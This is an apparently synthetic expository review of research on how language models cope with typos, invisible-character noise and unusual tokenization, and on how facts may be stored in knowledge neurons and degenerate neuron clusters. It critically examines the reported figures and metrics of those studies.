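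In the remaining five models, the results were as follows, in the same format as before:

| Model | All heads on | Random heads off | Typo heads off | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100, 86 | 87, 80 | 81, 75 | 86%, 92%, 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100, 93 | 80, 76 | 89, 81 | 93%, 95%, 91% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100, 95 | 35, 33 | 69, 67 | 95%, 94%, 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 100, 92 | 97, 88 | 46, 41 | 92%, 91%, 89% |
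| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100, 92 | 55, 53 | 39, 37 | 92%, 96%, 95% |

Turning off the typo heads lowered retention by no more than 3 points in any of these models, and raised it in three of them. The typo heads of Qwen 2.5 3B are clearly important, but they matter just as much for correctly spelled definitions as for misspelled ones. Accuracy on correctly spelled definitions dropped to 46 percent with the typo heads off, but stayed at 97 percent with random heads off instead.

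The preprint and the published paper report the same figures but interpret them differently. In the two larger Gemma models, switching off random heads did more damage than switching off typo heads. The preprint concludes that typo heads matter less for fixing typos than other heads. The published version concludes that many heads cooperate to fix typos in larger models, while a few specific heads do so in the small 2B model. Neither interpretation accounts for the equally large losses on clean definitions. Gemma 2 27B lost 65 points on clean definitions without the random heads, so those heads are necessary for answering at all, and the result isn't evidence that they cooperate on typos. If the 2B model's typo heads specialised in fixing typos, switching them off should have lowered retention, but retention rose.

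Garg and Beck also argue against the idea that robustness depends on a few specialised heads. They used a small model built only from attention layers and trained to continue number sequences. When they replaced 30 percent of the numbers in each sequence with zeros, the model still predicted the next number correctly 67 percent of the time. They then made all eight heads in a layer attend evenly to every available token, one layer at a time, and accuracy averaged 65 percent across the ten layers.

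This result makes it unlikely that the model depends on specialised heads spread over many layers, but it doesn't rule out a single important layer. If accuracy had dropped from 67 to 47 percent for one layer and stayed the same for the other nine, the average would also have been 65 percent. The model continues number sequences, which contain no misspelled words to reassemble, so the result may not apply to typos in language.

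The best candidate for a specialised head is still head 3 in the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the subject of the exploratory study *Tracing Typos in LLMs*. The study switched off heads one at a time, which avoids the collapse that Tsuji and colleagues saw when they removed several heads from the same model. Their method would probably not select head 3, because it also joins the fragments of correctly spelled words. A head that responds equally to typos and split words should have a typo score near zero.

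*Tracing Typos in LLMs* also measured how much each head affected the model's average loss on a text with typos and on the same text without them. Head 3 had the largest effect. Head 14 in layer 15, the last layer, affected the loss on both texts. The experimenter identified it as an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and raises the probability of whatever came next. The experimenter later abandoned this measure because loss depends on much more than whether the model corrects the typos.

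*Word Form Matters* lists head 14 in the last layer of the instruction-tuned version of this model as one of three heads there that specialise in word form. This is probably the same head if the two studies number heads the same way, as their shared focus on head 3 of the first layer suggests. It is a poor candidate for a typo specialist because of its effect on text without typos. The attention patterns in *Word Form Matters* support this conclusion, since all three heads attended strongly to a word's own tokens even when its letters were in the right order.

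## How do models answer when noise follows every character?

An ordinary typo misspells a word and also splits it into smaller tokens, so it's hard to tell which does the harm. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) used a much harsher perturbation whose effects are easier to separate. They inserted an invisible character after every character in GSM8K maths problems, including spaces. The text looks unchanged, but the tokenizer can no longer use its whole-word tokens. "The" reaches the model as "T", noise, "h", noise, "e", noise.

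The invisible characters are variation selectors, which normally tell software how to display the preceding character when it has more than one visual form. The experimenters picked them at random from the 256 that exist. People don't type them by accident, but someone might insert them to get text past a filter. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that adding them to exam questions could also discourage cheating by making the questions harder for a model to read.

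The first version of the study covered only invisible characters, and a 2026 revision added typos and shuffled letters. The study's stated scope includes code generation, but all the results below come from GSM8K, where guessing hardly helps. Brackets show retention.

| Model | Clean | 1 insertion | 2 insertions | 3 insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 (94%) | 80.0 (85%) | 70.6 (75%) |
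| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 (85%) | 61.0 (63%) | 32.8 (34%) |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking mode | 96.4 | 79.8 (83%) | 52.2 (54%) | 36.6 (38%) |
| Qwen3 235B, standard mode | 94.8 | 66.3 (70%) | 34.3 (36%) | 19.9 (21%) |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking mode | 95.6 | 57.5 (60%) | 7.0 (7%) | 2.2 (2%) |
| Qwen3 30B, standard mode | 94.1 | 43.4 (46%) | 4.7 (5%) | 2.6 (3%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 10.0 (11%) | 1.1 (1%) | 1.1 (1%) |

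All seven models score between 93 and 97 percent on clean problems, but their scores range from 10 to 88.5 percent with one insertion per character. DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat are the thinking and standard modes of DeepSeek V3.1. Thinking mode did better in all three pairs with one insertion.

The comparison between families has two weaknesses. Zhuo and colleagues ran the models in the first four rows through online services and the others on their own machines. A service may clean up its input before the model reads it, although the steady fall in scores shows that plenty of noise still reached the models. Tokenizers may also use different numbers of tokens for an invisible character, so the same insertion could add more noise tokens for some models than for others.

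Zhuo and colleagues conclude that larger Qwen3 models are consistently more robust. This holds for the largest and smallest models, but with one insertion the 14B model scored 11.7 percent, below the 8B model (18.8 percent) and the 4B model (15.1 percent).

The revision's typos are also severe. Each affected word gets four errors in a row: a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion. DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 74.8 percent with 30 percent of words affected and 16.0 percent with every eligible word affected. Shuffling all the letters of every eligible word, as in "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi", hardly affected its score, which was still 90.4 percent. Both perturbations leave numerals and words of one or two letters unchanged. The difference fits the idea that a model can recover a word much more easily when all its letters are present than when some are missing or wrong.

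The type of damage also changes which model looks best. Llama 3.1 70B beat Qwen3 30B in standard mode by 62.5 to 48.2 percent when 30 percent of the words had typos, but it did far worse with invisible characters.

### Fragmentation without noise

To measure how much of the harm comes from fragmentation, Zhuo and colleagues gave models the original problems as single-character tokens, with nothing inserted. Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.3 percent. Breaking the text into characters therefore lowered its score by about 5 points, while adding one invisible character after each character lowered it by a further 78. Qwen3 30B scored 91.4 percent on single characters. Cutting each word at a random point and tokenizing the two halves separately lowered each model's score by less than one point.

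Small models handled the noise much worse. Qwen3 0.6B fell from 58.9 to 24.0 percent on single characters, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82.8 to 69.6 percent.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested the same ability on 20 benchmarks. They compared a model's normal tokenization with a random finer one and with single characters, leaving the text itself unchanged. The figures are average retention:

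| Instruction-tuned model | Random tokenization | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

OLMo's figures show that fragmentation alone can seriously harm even a moderate-sized model. Performance generally fell as the tokens became smaller. All three models kept more of their score on free-response questions than on multiple-choice ones, even though guessing raises multiple-choice scores. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model writing a longer answer benefits from its own output, which is tokenized normally and soon makes up much of the recent text.

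An unusual tokenization can even improve a model's answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered 36.5 percent of sums with ten-digit numbers correctly when its tokenizer grouped the digits from the left, so that 1000000 became "100", "000", "0". Grouping them from the right, as "1", "000", "000", raised this to 70.2 percent. Single-character tokens also helped it count letters and identify what code does.

Zhuo and colleagues found a similar benefit from fragmentation by accident when they used the visible letter "A" as noise. Qwen3 30B scored only 3.2 percent with one "A" after every character, lower than with two. The tokenizer had often merged the "A" with a neighbouring letter into one token. The anomaly disappeared when they forced every character into its own token, because this kept the noise separate from the real letters.

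Accuracy also depends on how varied the noise is. Qwen3 30B scored 67.1 percent with a single kind of invisible character but 2.2 percent with all 256 kinds, apparently with three insertions per character in both cases. A model can apparently learn to ignore a recurring symbol, but it struggles when the noise keeps changing.

### When does this tolerance appear in training?

Zheng and colleagues compared successive training stages of OLMo 2 and of Tülu 3, a model family built on Llama 3.1. The base models wrote near-gibberish when given instructions in single-character tokens. At most 32 percent of the words in their replies were among the 10,000 most common English words. One reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement over the base models came with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples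 of instructions and good replies.

To find out which part of that stage mattered, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.2 1B in several ways. With the standard procedure, 79 percent of the words in its replies were common ones. Removing the template that separates the user's instruction from the reply reduced this to 7 percent. A plain question-and-answer format worked as a substitute, so the exact template didn't matter. When they kept the template but filled it with ordinary text split in two, instead of instructions and replies, the share was only 18 percent. The model needed both real instructions and a clear boundary between the two parts.

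The base models failed even though they could recognise the words. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to repeat an unusually tokenized word, correcting any typos, the base version succeeded 90.8 percent of the time and the tuned version 92.0 percent. They then showed each model a misspelled word and an unusually tokenized but correctly spelled one, and asked which was misspelled. The base model was right 48.2 percent of the time and the tuned model 55.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

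They suggest that both versions understand the words but take them to be misspelled. A base model continues text in the style it has seen, so it imitates the supposed misspellings. A tuned model has learned to reply fluently however the instruction is written. This would also explain why instruction tuning gave no consistent advantage in Kodavali and Singh's multiple-choice tests with typos, since a base model that only has to pick an option has little opportunity to imitate bad spelling.

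The misspelling test seems to conflict with the typo neurons of Tsuji and colleagues, which by definition respond more to misspelled words than to split ones. The two results could both be right if the model distinguishes misspelled words from split ones internally but can't use that distinction to answer a direct question. Zheng and colleagues also tested a different model from most of those Tsuji and colleagues studied, though both studies included some form of Llama 3.1 8B.

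### Explicit denoising: writing out a clean question

A model can deal with noise either by writing out a corrected version of the question before answering (explicit denoising) or by recovering the meaning inside its layers without writing the correction down (implicit denoising).

Zhuo and colleagues sorted the responses of Qwen3 30B in standard mode by whether it had rewritten the problem correctly, with errors or omissions, or not at all. They then told the model that the text contained invisible, meaningless characters and asked it to remove them first, or gave it one worked example of removing them. The figures in brackets are the shares of responses in each group that reached the right answer, with one insertion per character.

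| Prompt | Correct rewrite | Faulty rewrite | No rewrite | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 22.4% (93%) | 44.9% (28%) | 32.7% (33%) | 43.4% |
| Instruction to remove noise | 82.2% (76%) | 17.2% (28%) | 0.5% (0%) | 66.0% |
| One worked example | 87.5% (85%) | 12.4% (40%) | 0.1% (0%) | 78.8% |

Without being asked to, the model rewrote about two-thirds of the problems. Zhuo and colleagues report that it solved 49.6 percent of the problems it rewrote and 33 percent of those it didn't, which they call a positive relationship between rewriting and success. But the model was right slightly less often after a faulty rewrite than after no rewrite, so the whole advantage comes from correct rewrites. Since a model can only correctly rewrite a problem it can read, the correlation may simply mean that the model solves the problems it can read.

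The effect of the prompts is better evidence, because the problems stayed the same. The instruction raised accuracy by about 23 points and the worked example by 35. Neither isolates the effect of rewriting, though, because the instruction also describes what is wrong with the text and the example shows what the noise looks like. Either might help even a model that answered directly.

The worked example's benefit shrinks quickly as the noise increases. With two insertions, it raised accuracy from 4.7 to 20.8 percent. The model then tried to rewrite nearly every problem, but 80 percent of its rewrites were faulty.

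Llama 3.1 70B scored much higher when the prompt included a worked example. Without added prompting, it rewrote only 5 percent of the problems and scored 10.0 percent. The instruction alone raised its score to only 16.2 percent. With one worked example, it rewrote every problem, about half of them correctly, and scored 50.8 percent. The model could therefore read much of the text but didn't do so without a demonstration, so an inability to read it was not the main cause of the sharp drop in the first table.

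These categories are rough because Qwen3 30B classified its own responses, comparing them with the clean problems. The classification prompt also counts a direct translation as no rewrite. The instructions to the Qwen models were in Chinese, so some responses in the last group may have contained a good Chinese version of the problem.

The results for typos give another reason for doubt. A model that has restored a problem should solve it about as often as the clean version, which Qwen3 30B solves 94 percent of the time. With four errors in every eligible word, the classifier labeled 16 percent of all responses as containing a correct rewrite, but only 3 percent of those responses reached the right answer. Many of these rewrites were probably fluent but wrong.

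With visible damage, the model needed no encouragement to rewrite. It did so in 97 percent of its responses when 30 percent of the words had typos, and in over 99 percent when the same share of words had shuffled letters. So Zhuo and colleagues compared an instruction to rewrite with an instruction not to:

| Perturbation | No instruction | Must rewrite | Must not rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in 30% of words | 48.2 | 48.7 | 47.6 |
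| Typos in 50% of words | 29.5 | 25.3 | 28.1 |
| Letters shuffled in 30% of words | 71.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
| Letters shuffled in 50% of words | 60.5 | 64.6 | 56.6 |
| Letters shuffled in all words | 40.7 | 34.5 | 35.0 |

Rewriting seems to help with moderate shuffling, where the model scores 7 or 8 points higher when told to rewrite than when told not to. With typos in 30 percent of words, the difference is 1.1 points, about 15 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, which is too small to support the paper's claim of a benefit. With more typos, the model did better when told not to rewrite. It can't copy the correct spelling from a word that has lost some of its letters, and if it writes a wrong guess into the clean version, that guess may be harder to reconsider than the damaged word.

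### Implicit denoising: recovering the words inside the layers

Qwen3 30B still solved 68.8 percent of the problems when 30 percent of their words had shuffled letters. If it obeyed the instruction not to rewrite, the last column of that table is the strongest evidence for implicit denoising. Models given clean text in single-character tokens also started solving the problem without commenting on the tokens or trying to join them.

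Zhuo and colleagues offer four further pieces of evidence. The first is that when a model does rewrite noisy text, it writes whole words. Given "t", noise, "h", noise, "e", noise, it produces "the" as one token, even when the clean text in the worked example was split into single characters. The model must have combined the letters internally before writing the word. But Zheng and colleagues found that models almost always write in normal tokens however the input is tokenized, so whole-word output partly reflects a general tendency. It also doesn't show whether the model combined the letters while reading the noisy word or only later, as it prepared to write the clean one.

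The second is that longer noisy text does more harm. The experimenters put an irrelevant story before each problem and added an invisible character after every character of both. Qwen3 30B's accuracy fell from 43.4 percent with no story to 37.0, 28.9 and 5.2 percent as the story got longer. The longest story did almost no harm when the text was clean. Zhuo and colleagues argue that a model following a fixed rule, such as skipping every second character, would not be affected by extra text with the same pattern. That is true of a computer program, but a model that follows the rule imperfectly would also make more mistakes in a longer text.

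They also say that length does no harm when the noise consists of typos or shuffled letters, and their scores mostly agree. The exception is text with every word shuffled, where accuracy drops from 40.7 percent to about 1 percent when any story precedes the problem. They don't comment on this drop. It may be an error in the table, which also gives 3.5 percent for clean problems with the middle story, a score that looks impossible next to those above 93 for the other stories. If the drop is real, invisible characters are not the only noise that makes length harmful.

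Third, they compared the model's hidden states on clean and noisy text at the end of each word, averaging the cosine similarity over all layers but the last. The similarity declined as the text went on. This is consistent with a denoising process that works imperfectly and deteriorates, but equally consistent with noise accumulating and nothing removing it. A comparison with unrelated text, or between problems the model solved and problems it failed, would help distinguish these explanations.

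Finally, an attention map of Qwen3 14B shows that some heads attend mostly to the real characters and ignore the noise. These heads look like good candidates for a filter. But the map comes from text with three insertions per character, on which Qwen3 14B solved only 0.3 percent of the problems, so whatever the heads do wasn't enough to produce correct answers. The experimenters also didn't switch the heads off, so the specificity test still hasn't been done.

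Zhuo and colleagues suggest that rotary encoding helps with shuffled letters because it gives nearby characters similar positions, which lets attention treat them as a set. They didn't test this by changing the encoding. Llama 3.1 70B also uses rotary encoding but scored only 35.8 percent with every word shuffled, while DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 90.4 percent, so the encoding can't explain the difference between models.

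Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't traced implicit denoising to particular components. The evidence is more direct for text split into single characters without noise. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, by Yang, Yang and colleagues, reports that models rebuild the whole words in their hidden states.

### Does prompting for correction help with ordinary typos?

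Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, tested a two-step method in which a language model corrects the question and GPT-3.5-Turbo then answers it using an automatically written prompt. They also tested each step alone, and a single prompt that asked the model to both correct and answer the question. The results below are for questions with shuffled or replaced letters. AQUA is a set of multiple-choice maths problems, and SingleEq contains simple word problems.

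| Condition | AQUA | GSM8K | SingleEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean question | 74.0 | 75.7 | 95.7 |
| Perturbed question | 57.9 | 69.1 | 89.2 |
| Correct and answer in one prompt | 53.2 | 69.1 | 83.7 |
| Correct first, then answer | 61.0 | 73.8 | 94.7 |
| Correct first, then answer with the special prompt | 63.0 | 73.9 | 95.3 |

Correcting the text in a separate step recovered 71 percent of the loss on GSM8K and 85 percent on SingleEq, but only 19 percent on AQUA. Correcting and answering in one prompt made no difference on GSM8K and worsened results on SingleEq and AQUA. When similar-sounding words replaced the originals, the single prompt helped only on AQUA.

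This agrees with Zhuo and colleagues' tests, where the rewriting instruction had a small effect on typos. Telling a model to rewrite the question helps most when it wouldn't otherwise do so, as with invisible characters. Mu and colleagues argue that correcting and reasoning compete when a model has to do both at once. Alternatively, a separate correction step may help by removing the damaged question from the model's input, so that it can't mislead the model again.

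The gains may also come partly from using a stronger model. GPT-4o wrote the prompts for both steps. The paper also names it as an example of a model that could make the corrections, but doesn't make clear which model made them in the experiments. When GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the prompts instead, the full method scored 68.6 percent on GSM8K, no better than leaving the errors in. It still raised the score on AQUA from 57.9 to 62.2 percent, and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, from 56.9 to 73.5 percent.

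An ordinary spellchecker replaces each unknown word with a likely dictionary word and ignores context. Using one raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA by about 5 points but lowered it on SingleEq from 89.2 to 86.4 percent. Mu and colleagues attribute the loss to wrong corrections of important words.

On AQUA, the full method used an average of 1,493 tokens per question, compared with 628 for asking directly. Nearly half of the 1,493 tokens came from writing the two prompts, which is done only once but was averaged over only 254 questions. Once the prompts exist, each further question takes about 795 tokens, 27 percent more than asking directly.

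More capable models lost far fewer correct answers to the noise. When letters were shuffled and replaced in the same 254 AQUA questions, GPT-4o answered one fewer correctly, o3-mini two fewer and o1-mini seven fewer. With the full method, GPT-4o answered six more correctly and o1-mini five more, while o3-mini answered one fewer.

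## How can one fact be stored in several sets of neurons?

After a model works out what a misspelled question means, it still has to recall the answer. One line of research proposes that a model stores the same fact in several sets of neurons, each able to produce the answer by itself, so a misspelled question that fails to activate one set may still activate another. The proposal builds on earlier claims that feed-forward layers work as a memory and that researchers can trace a fact to a handful of neurons in them.

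### Feed-forward layers as a memory

The first claim comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, the feed-forward part of a layer turns a position's representation $x$ into

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here the key $k_i$ is the stored pattern of neuron $i$, the value $v_i$ is the vector the neuron adds, and $f(x \cdot k_i)$ is its activation. The layer resembles a lookup table in which many entries can match at once, to different degrees.

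To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They collected the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the passages often shared a last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

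Geva and colleagues then translated each value into a ranking of possible next words. They checked whether the top word was the one that followed the passage that activated the neuron most. In the upper layers, the two words matched for up to 3.5 percent of neurons, compared with 0.0004 percent for random guesses.

These results concern patterns in text, not facts. They also show that a layer's prediction usually depends on more than one neuron. A typical passage activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single neuron in it. Feed-forward layers are still described as memories, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents this as one interpretation of what they do. The claim that particular neurons hold particular facts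 goes beyond that interpretation.

### Tracing a fact to its neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* looked for such neurons in BERT. It gave the model sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and scored how much each neuron contributed to the probability of "Dublin". The score of a neuron $w$ is

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

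where $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation on this sentence and $P(\alpha\bar{w})$ is the answer probability when the neuron is held at a fraction $\alpha$ of it. In words, the method raises the neuron from zero to its normal activation in small steps (20 in the experiments), measures at each step how fast the answer probability is rising, and adds up the rises. The technique is called integrated gradients. A single measurement at the normal activation could miss an important neuron, because the probability may already have levelled off by then.

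If the neuron is the only thing that changes, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the answer probability with the neuron on minus the probability with it off. This creates a problem for any fact stored in more than one set of neurons. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.6 when at least one of two neurons is on and 0.1 when both are off. Switching off only one neuron doesn't change the probability, so both score zero, although the answer depends on them.

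The software probably avoids this problem by changing many neurons together. The experimenters needed only 13.3 seconds per fact for nine prompts, far too little time to test BERT's 36,864 neurons one by one. When the two neurons in the example are increased together, their scores add up to their joint effect of 0.5, and each neuron can receive part of that total.

The highest-scoring neurons may also respond to grammar or to particular words. To filter these out, the experimenters compared several wordings of each fact, nearly nine on average. For each wording they selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one, then kept only those selected for most wordings. This left an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, mostly in the upper layers. The number is small partly because the experimenters adjusted the share of wordings in which a neuron had to appear until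 the average fell between 2 and 5.

Doubling the activations of these neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 31 percent on average, about as much as setting them to zero had lowered it. Different facts also had few of these neurons in common. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts about different relations shared 0.09.

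The method does not carry over easily to newer models. In the Llama models, each neuron's output is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, so researchers must decide which number to score. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) adapted the method to multiple-choice questions and tested it on Llama 2 7B. On questions about school subjects, changing the selected neurons affected unrelated questions as much as the intended ones. Some high-scoring neurons represented option letters or words such as "the". When the researchers favoured neurons specific to a few questions and removed the most common ones, suppressing the remaining neurons affected the intended questions 5.6 times as much as unrelated ones.

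### Degeneracy and duplication

Biologists use the word "degeneracy" for the ability of parts with different structures to do the same job. In the genetic code, for example, several codons stand for the same amino acid. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes two simulated networks of nerve cells that produce the same rhythm although their ion channels and synapses have completely different properties.

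*Network, degeneracy and bow tie* uses boats to explain how degeneracy differs from duplication. A duplicate engine protects a boat if the other breaks down, but both stop when the fuel runs out. Sails and oars, which propel a boat in different ways, are less likely to fail together, since the oars still work when there is no wind. *Networked buffering* points out that degenerate parts are interchangeable only under some conditions and behave differently under others.

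Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) applied the concept to language models in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*. In their example, a fact has ten knowledge neurons. Suppressing only neurons 1 and 2, or only neurons 3, 4 and 5, hardly lowers the answer probability, but suppressing all five lowers it a lot. Both sets therefore seem to store the fact. They are degenerate, not just redundant, if each also helps to store other facts, because deleting one set would then damage those other facts. Chen, Cao and colleagues call such neurons degenerate knowledge neurons.

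### The first search: pairs of neurons

Let $P(\mathcal{N})$ be the answer probability with all of a fact's knowledge neurons active, and $P(\mathcal{N} \setminus S)$ the probability with the neurons in $S$ suppressed. A set $d$ is degenerate if it meets two conditions:

$$P(\mathcal{N}) - P(\mathcal{N} \setminus S) \leq T_{\text{low}} \ \text{ for every } S \subsetneq d$$

$$P(\mathcal{N}) - P(\mathcal{N} \setminus d) > T_{\text{high}}$$

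Suppressing only part of the set must do little harm, and suppressing all of it must do a lot.

Checking every possible set of neurons quickly becomes impractical. Twenty knowledge neurons have about a million subsets but only 190 pairs, so Chen, Cao and colleagues searched only for pairs. They first selected the neurons that made little difference when removed individually, then tested these two at a time. This search could find only interchangeable stores that were single neurons.

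They found such pairs in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT. A multilingual model might hold two copies of a fact because it learned the fact in two languages, so they repeated the search in monolingual BERT and GPT-2 and found pairs there too.

One practical test used degenerate neurons to tell true statements from false ones, counting a statement as true if the neurons' average activation exceeded a threshold. For English facts in multilingual BERT, this method had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.54, compared with 0.36 when the model judged the statements itself. In another case the improvement was 167,150 percent, but only because the model's own judgment scored 0.0004. Because the test did not compare degenerate neurons with ordinary knowledge neurons, it shows that degenerate neurons carry some information about truth, but not that degeneracy has anything to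 do with it.

There is also little direct evidence that the pairs have other functions. The search measures only one fact at a time, so it can't distinguish degenerate neurons from exact duplicates. Studies of knowledge neurons in general offer indirect evidence. When Chen, Cao and colleagues suppressed or enhanced a fact's knowledge neurons in multilingual BERT, the probability of the English answer changed only about twice as much as that of an unrelated fact. The neurons therefore affect more than one fact, though this may be because they have a general role in answering.

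### The second search: clusters of neurons

*Cracking Factual Knowledge*, by much of the same team, removes the limit to pairs. It calls each interchangeable set a base degenerate component, $B_i$, and the collection of them, $D$, the fact's degenerate knowledge neurons. With $P(B_i)$ as the answer probability when $B_i$ is active, the definition has two functional conditions:

$$P(D) \approx P(B_i) \ \text{ for every } i \qquad\qquad P(\varnothing) \ll P(B_i)$$

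Any one component must be about as good as all of them together, and without any of them the probability must be far lower.

*Cracking Factual Knowledge* finds the components with a method called Neuronal Topology Clustering. It starts with the knowledge neurons for a fact and assumes that neurons that store something together are strongly connected. The method has three steps.

**Measuring distance.** The distance between two knowledge neurons in adjacent layers is the inverse of the weight that connects them, $d_{AB} = |1/w_{AB}|$. A weight of 0.5 gives a distance of 2, and a weight of 0.1 gives 10. For neurons further apart, the method adds up the distances along the shortest route through other knowledge neurons. Neurons in the same layer are infinitely far apart, but they can still join the same cluster through a neuron in another layer.

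**Finding stable clusters.** The method raises a distance threshold $R$ from zero and joins two neurons once $R$ exceeds the distance between them. Suppose neuron b is at a distance of 2 from a, 3 from c and 9 from d, and all the other distances are larger. Once $R$ passes 2, a and b form a cluster, which c joins at 3 and d joins at 9. The cluster {a, b} lasts from 2 to 3, a persistence of 1, while {a, b, c} lasts from 3 to 9, a persistence of 6. The method keeps clusters with more than half the greatest persistence. If we leave out the final cluster of all four neurons, which never merges with anything, only {a, b, c} qualifies. This approach comes from topological data analysis, in which a structure that survives over a wide range of scales is less likely to be noise.

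A stable cluster counts as a base degenerate component if the answer has a probability of at least 0.3 when that cluster is active.

The distances depend on a simplified picture of the network. In a transformer, no single weight joins two neurons in adjacent feed-forward layers. The first neuron adds its value to the running representation, attention adds more information, and the second neuron compares the result with its key. One could define a connection weight as the match between that value and that key, but *Cracking Factual Knowledge* gives no formula for it. The running representation also carries a neuron's output directly to every later layer, so the output doesn't have to pass through other knowledge neurons. The paper acknowledges other simplifications, including that it ignores the sign of the weights, so two neurons count as close even if one strongly inhibits the other.

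The final check is weaker than the definition. If an answer has a probability of 0.9 with all components active and 0.3 with only one, that component passes, even though 0.3 is far below 0.9. The check also omits the second condition, so a cluster that contributes nothing will pass if the rest of the network can produce the answer on its own. Only the experiment that follows tests whether the answer needs the components. As in the earlier search, no step checks whether a component also helps store other facts.

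### Switching the components off one after another

The experimenters applied the method to GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b, using facts that can change over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. They then suppressed one component, then two, and so on until all were suppressed. The answer probability fell by less than 20 percent while at least one component was active, and by roughly 40 to 60 percent when none were.

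We would expect the jump if the components can replace one another. But the answer kept about half its original probability even with every component off, so the model can also draw the fact from elsewhere. The size of the jump also varied. For LLaMA2-7b, the vertical axes of the plots for sets of three and six components end below 40 percent, so the final drops there must have been smaller than the stated range.

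One of the exclusions may also have made the average drop look larger. The experimenters left out facts for which the answer probability changed by more than 900 percent, because they judged that the model had never really learned them. A probability can't fall by more than 100 percent, so this rule can remove only cases in which suppressing the neurons made the correct answer more than ten times as likely.

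### The Generalized Curvature Ratio

To compare its method with others, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* introduces a measure of how sudden the final drop is. Let $\Delta_j$ be the percentage by which the answer probability falls when $j$ of the $n$ components are off. The Generalized Curvature Ratio (GCR) is

$$\text{GCR} = \frac{\left|\Delta_n - \mu\right|}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the partial drops, $\Delta_1$ to $\Delta_{n-1}$.

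Suppose a fact has four components, and the probability falls by 5, 8 and 6 percent when one, two and three of them are off, and by 50 percent when all four are off. The mean partial drop is 6.33 and the population standard deviation is 1.25, so the ratio is $(50 - 6.33)/1.25 \approx 35$. With the sample standard deviation, the ratio would be about 29. The paper doesn't specify the formula.

Because the ratio divides by the spread of the partial drops, it can be very large simply because they happen to be similar:

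| Partial drops (%) | Full drop (%) | GCR |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 8, 6 | 50 | 35 |
| 1, 10, 8 | 50 | 11 |
| 6.2, 6.4, 6.4 | 50 | 463 |
| 40, 40.5, 41 | 50 | 23 |
| 20, 21, 22 | 5 | 20 |

The first three rows differ only in the spread; their average partial drop and full drop are the same. In the fourth row, losing a single component causes a 40 percent drop, so the components are poor substitutes for one another, yet the ratio is fairly high. In the last row, the drop is smaller when all the components are off than when only some are, but the ratio is still 20 because the formula takes the absolute value.

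A set of three components has only two partial drops, which can easily be close together. This may be why three-component sets produced the highest score in the comparison, 58.58 for GPT-2.

A set of two components has only one partial drop, so there is no spread to divide by, and the paper uses the difference $|\Delta_2 - \Delta_1|$ instead. This difference is in percentage points, while the score for larger sets is a ratio, but the reported averages combine the two. The table below separates them. Its columns for three or more components average the scores reported for each set size.

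| Method | GPT-2: two | GPT-2: three or more | GPT-2: reported average | LLaMA2-7b: two | LLaMA2-7b: three or more | LLaMA2-7b: reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronal Topology Clustering | 45.10 | 23.16 | 26.82 | 12.80 | 11.43 | 11.63 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 1.37 | 10.54 | 8.71 | 15.66 | 5.33 | 10.50 |
| K-Means | 14.60 | 5.36 | 6.68 | 13.30 | 5.00 | 6.18 |
| DBSCAN | 14.17 | 5.15 | 6.43 | 8.41 | 4.28 | 4.87 |
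| The earlier search for pairs | 1.68 | none | 1.68 | 2.98 | none | 2.98 |

The paper emphasises the result for GPT-2, where the new method's average of 26.82 is about three times the next best, 8.71. For LLaMA2-7b, the larger and more modern model, the new method averages 11.63 and the next best 10.50. That comparison is also misleading, because hierarchical clustering produced only two-component and three-component sets in LLaMA2-7b. Hierarchical clustering and K-Means both beat the new method on two-component sets, but the new method did best on every larger size.

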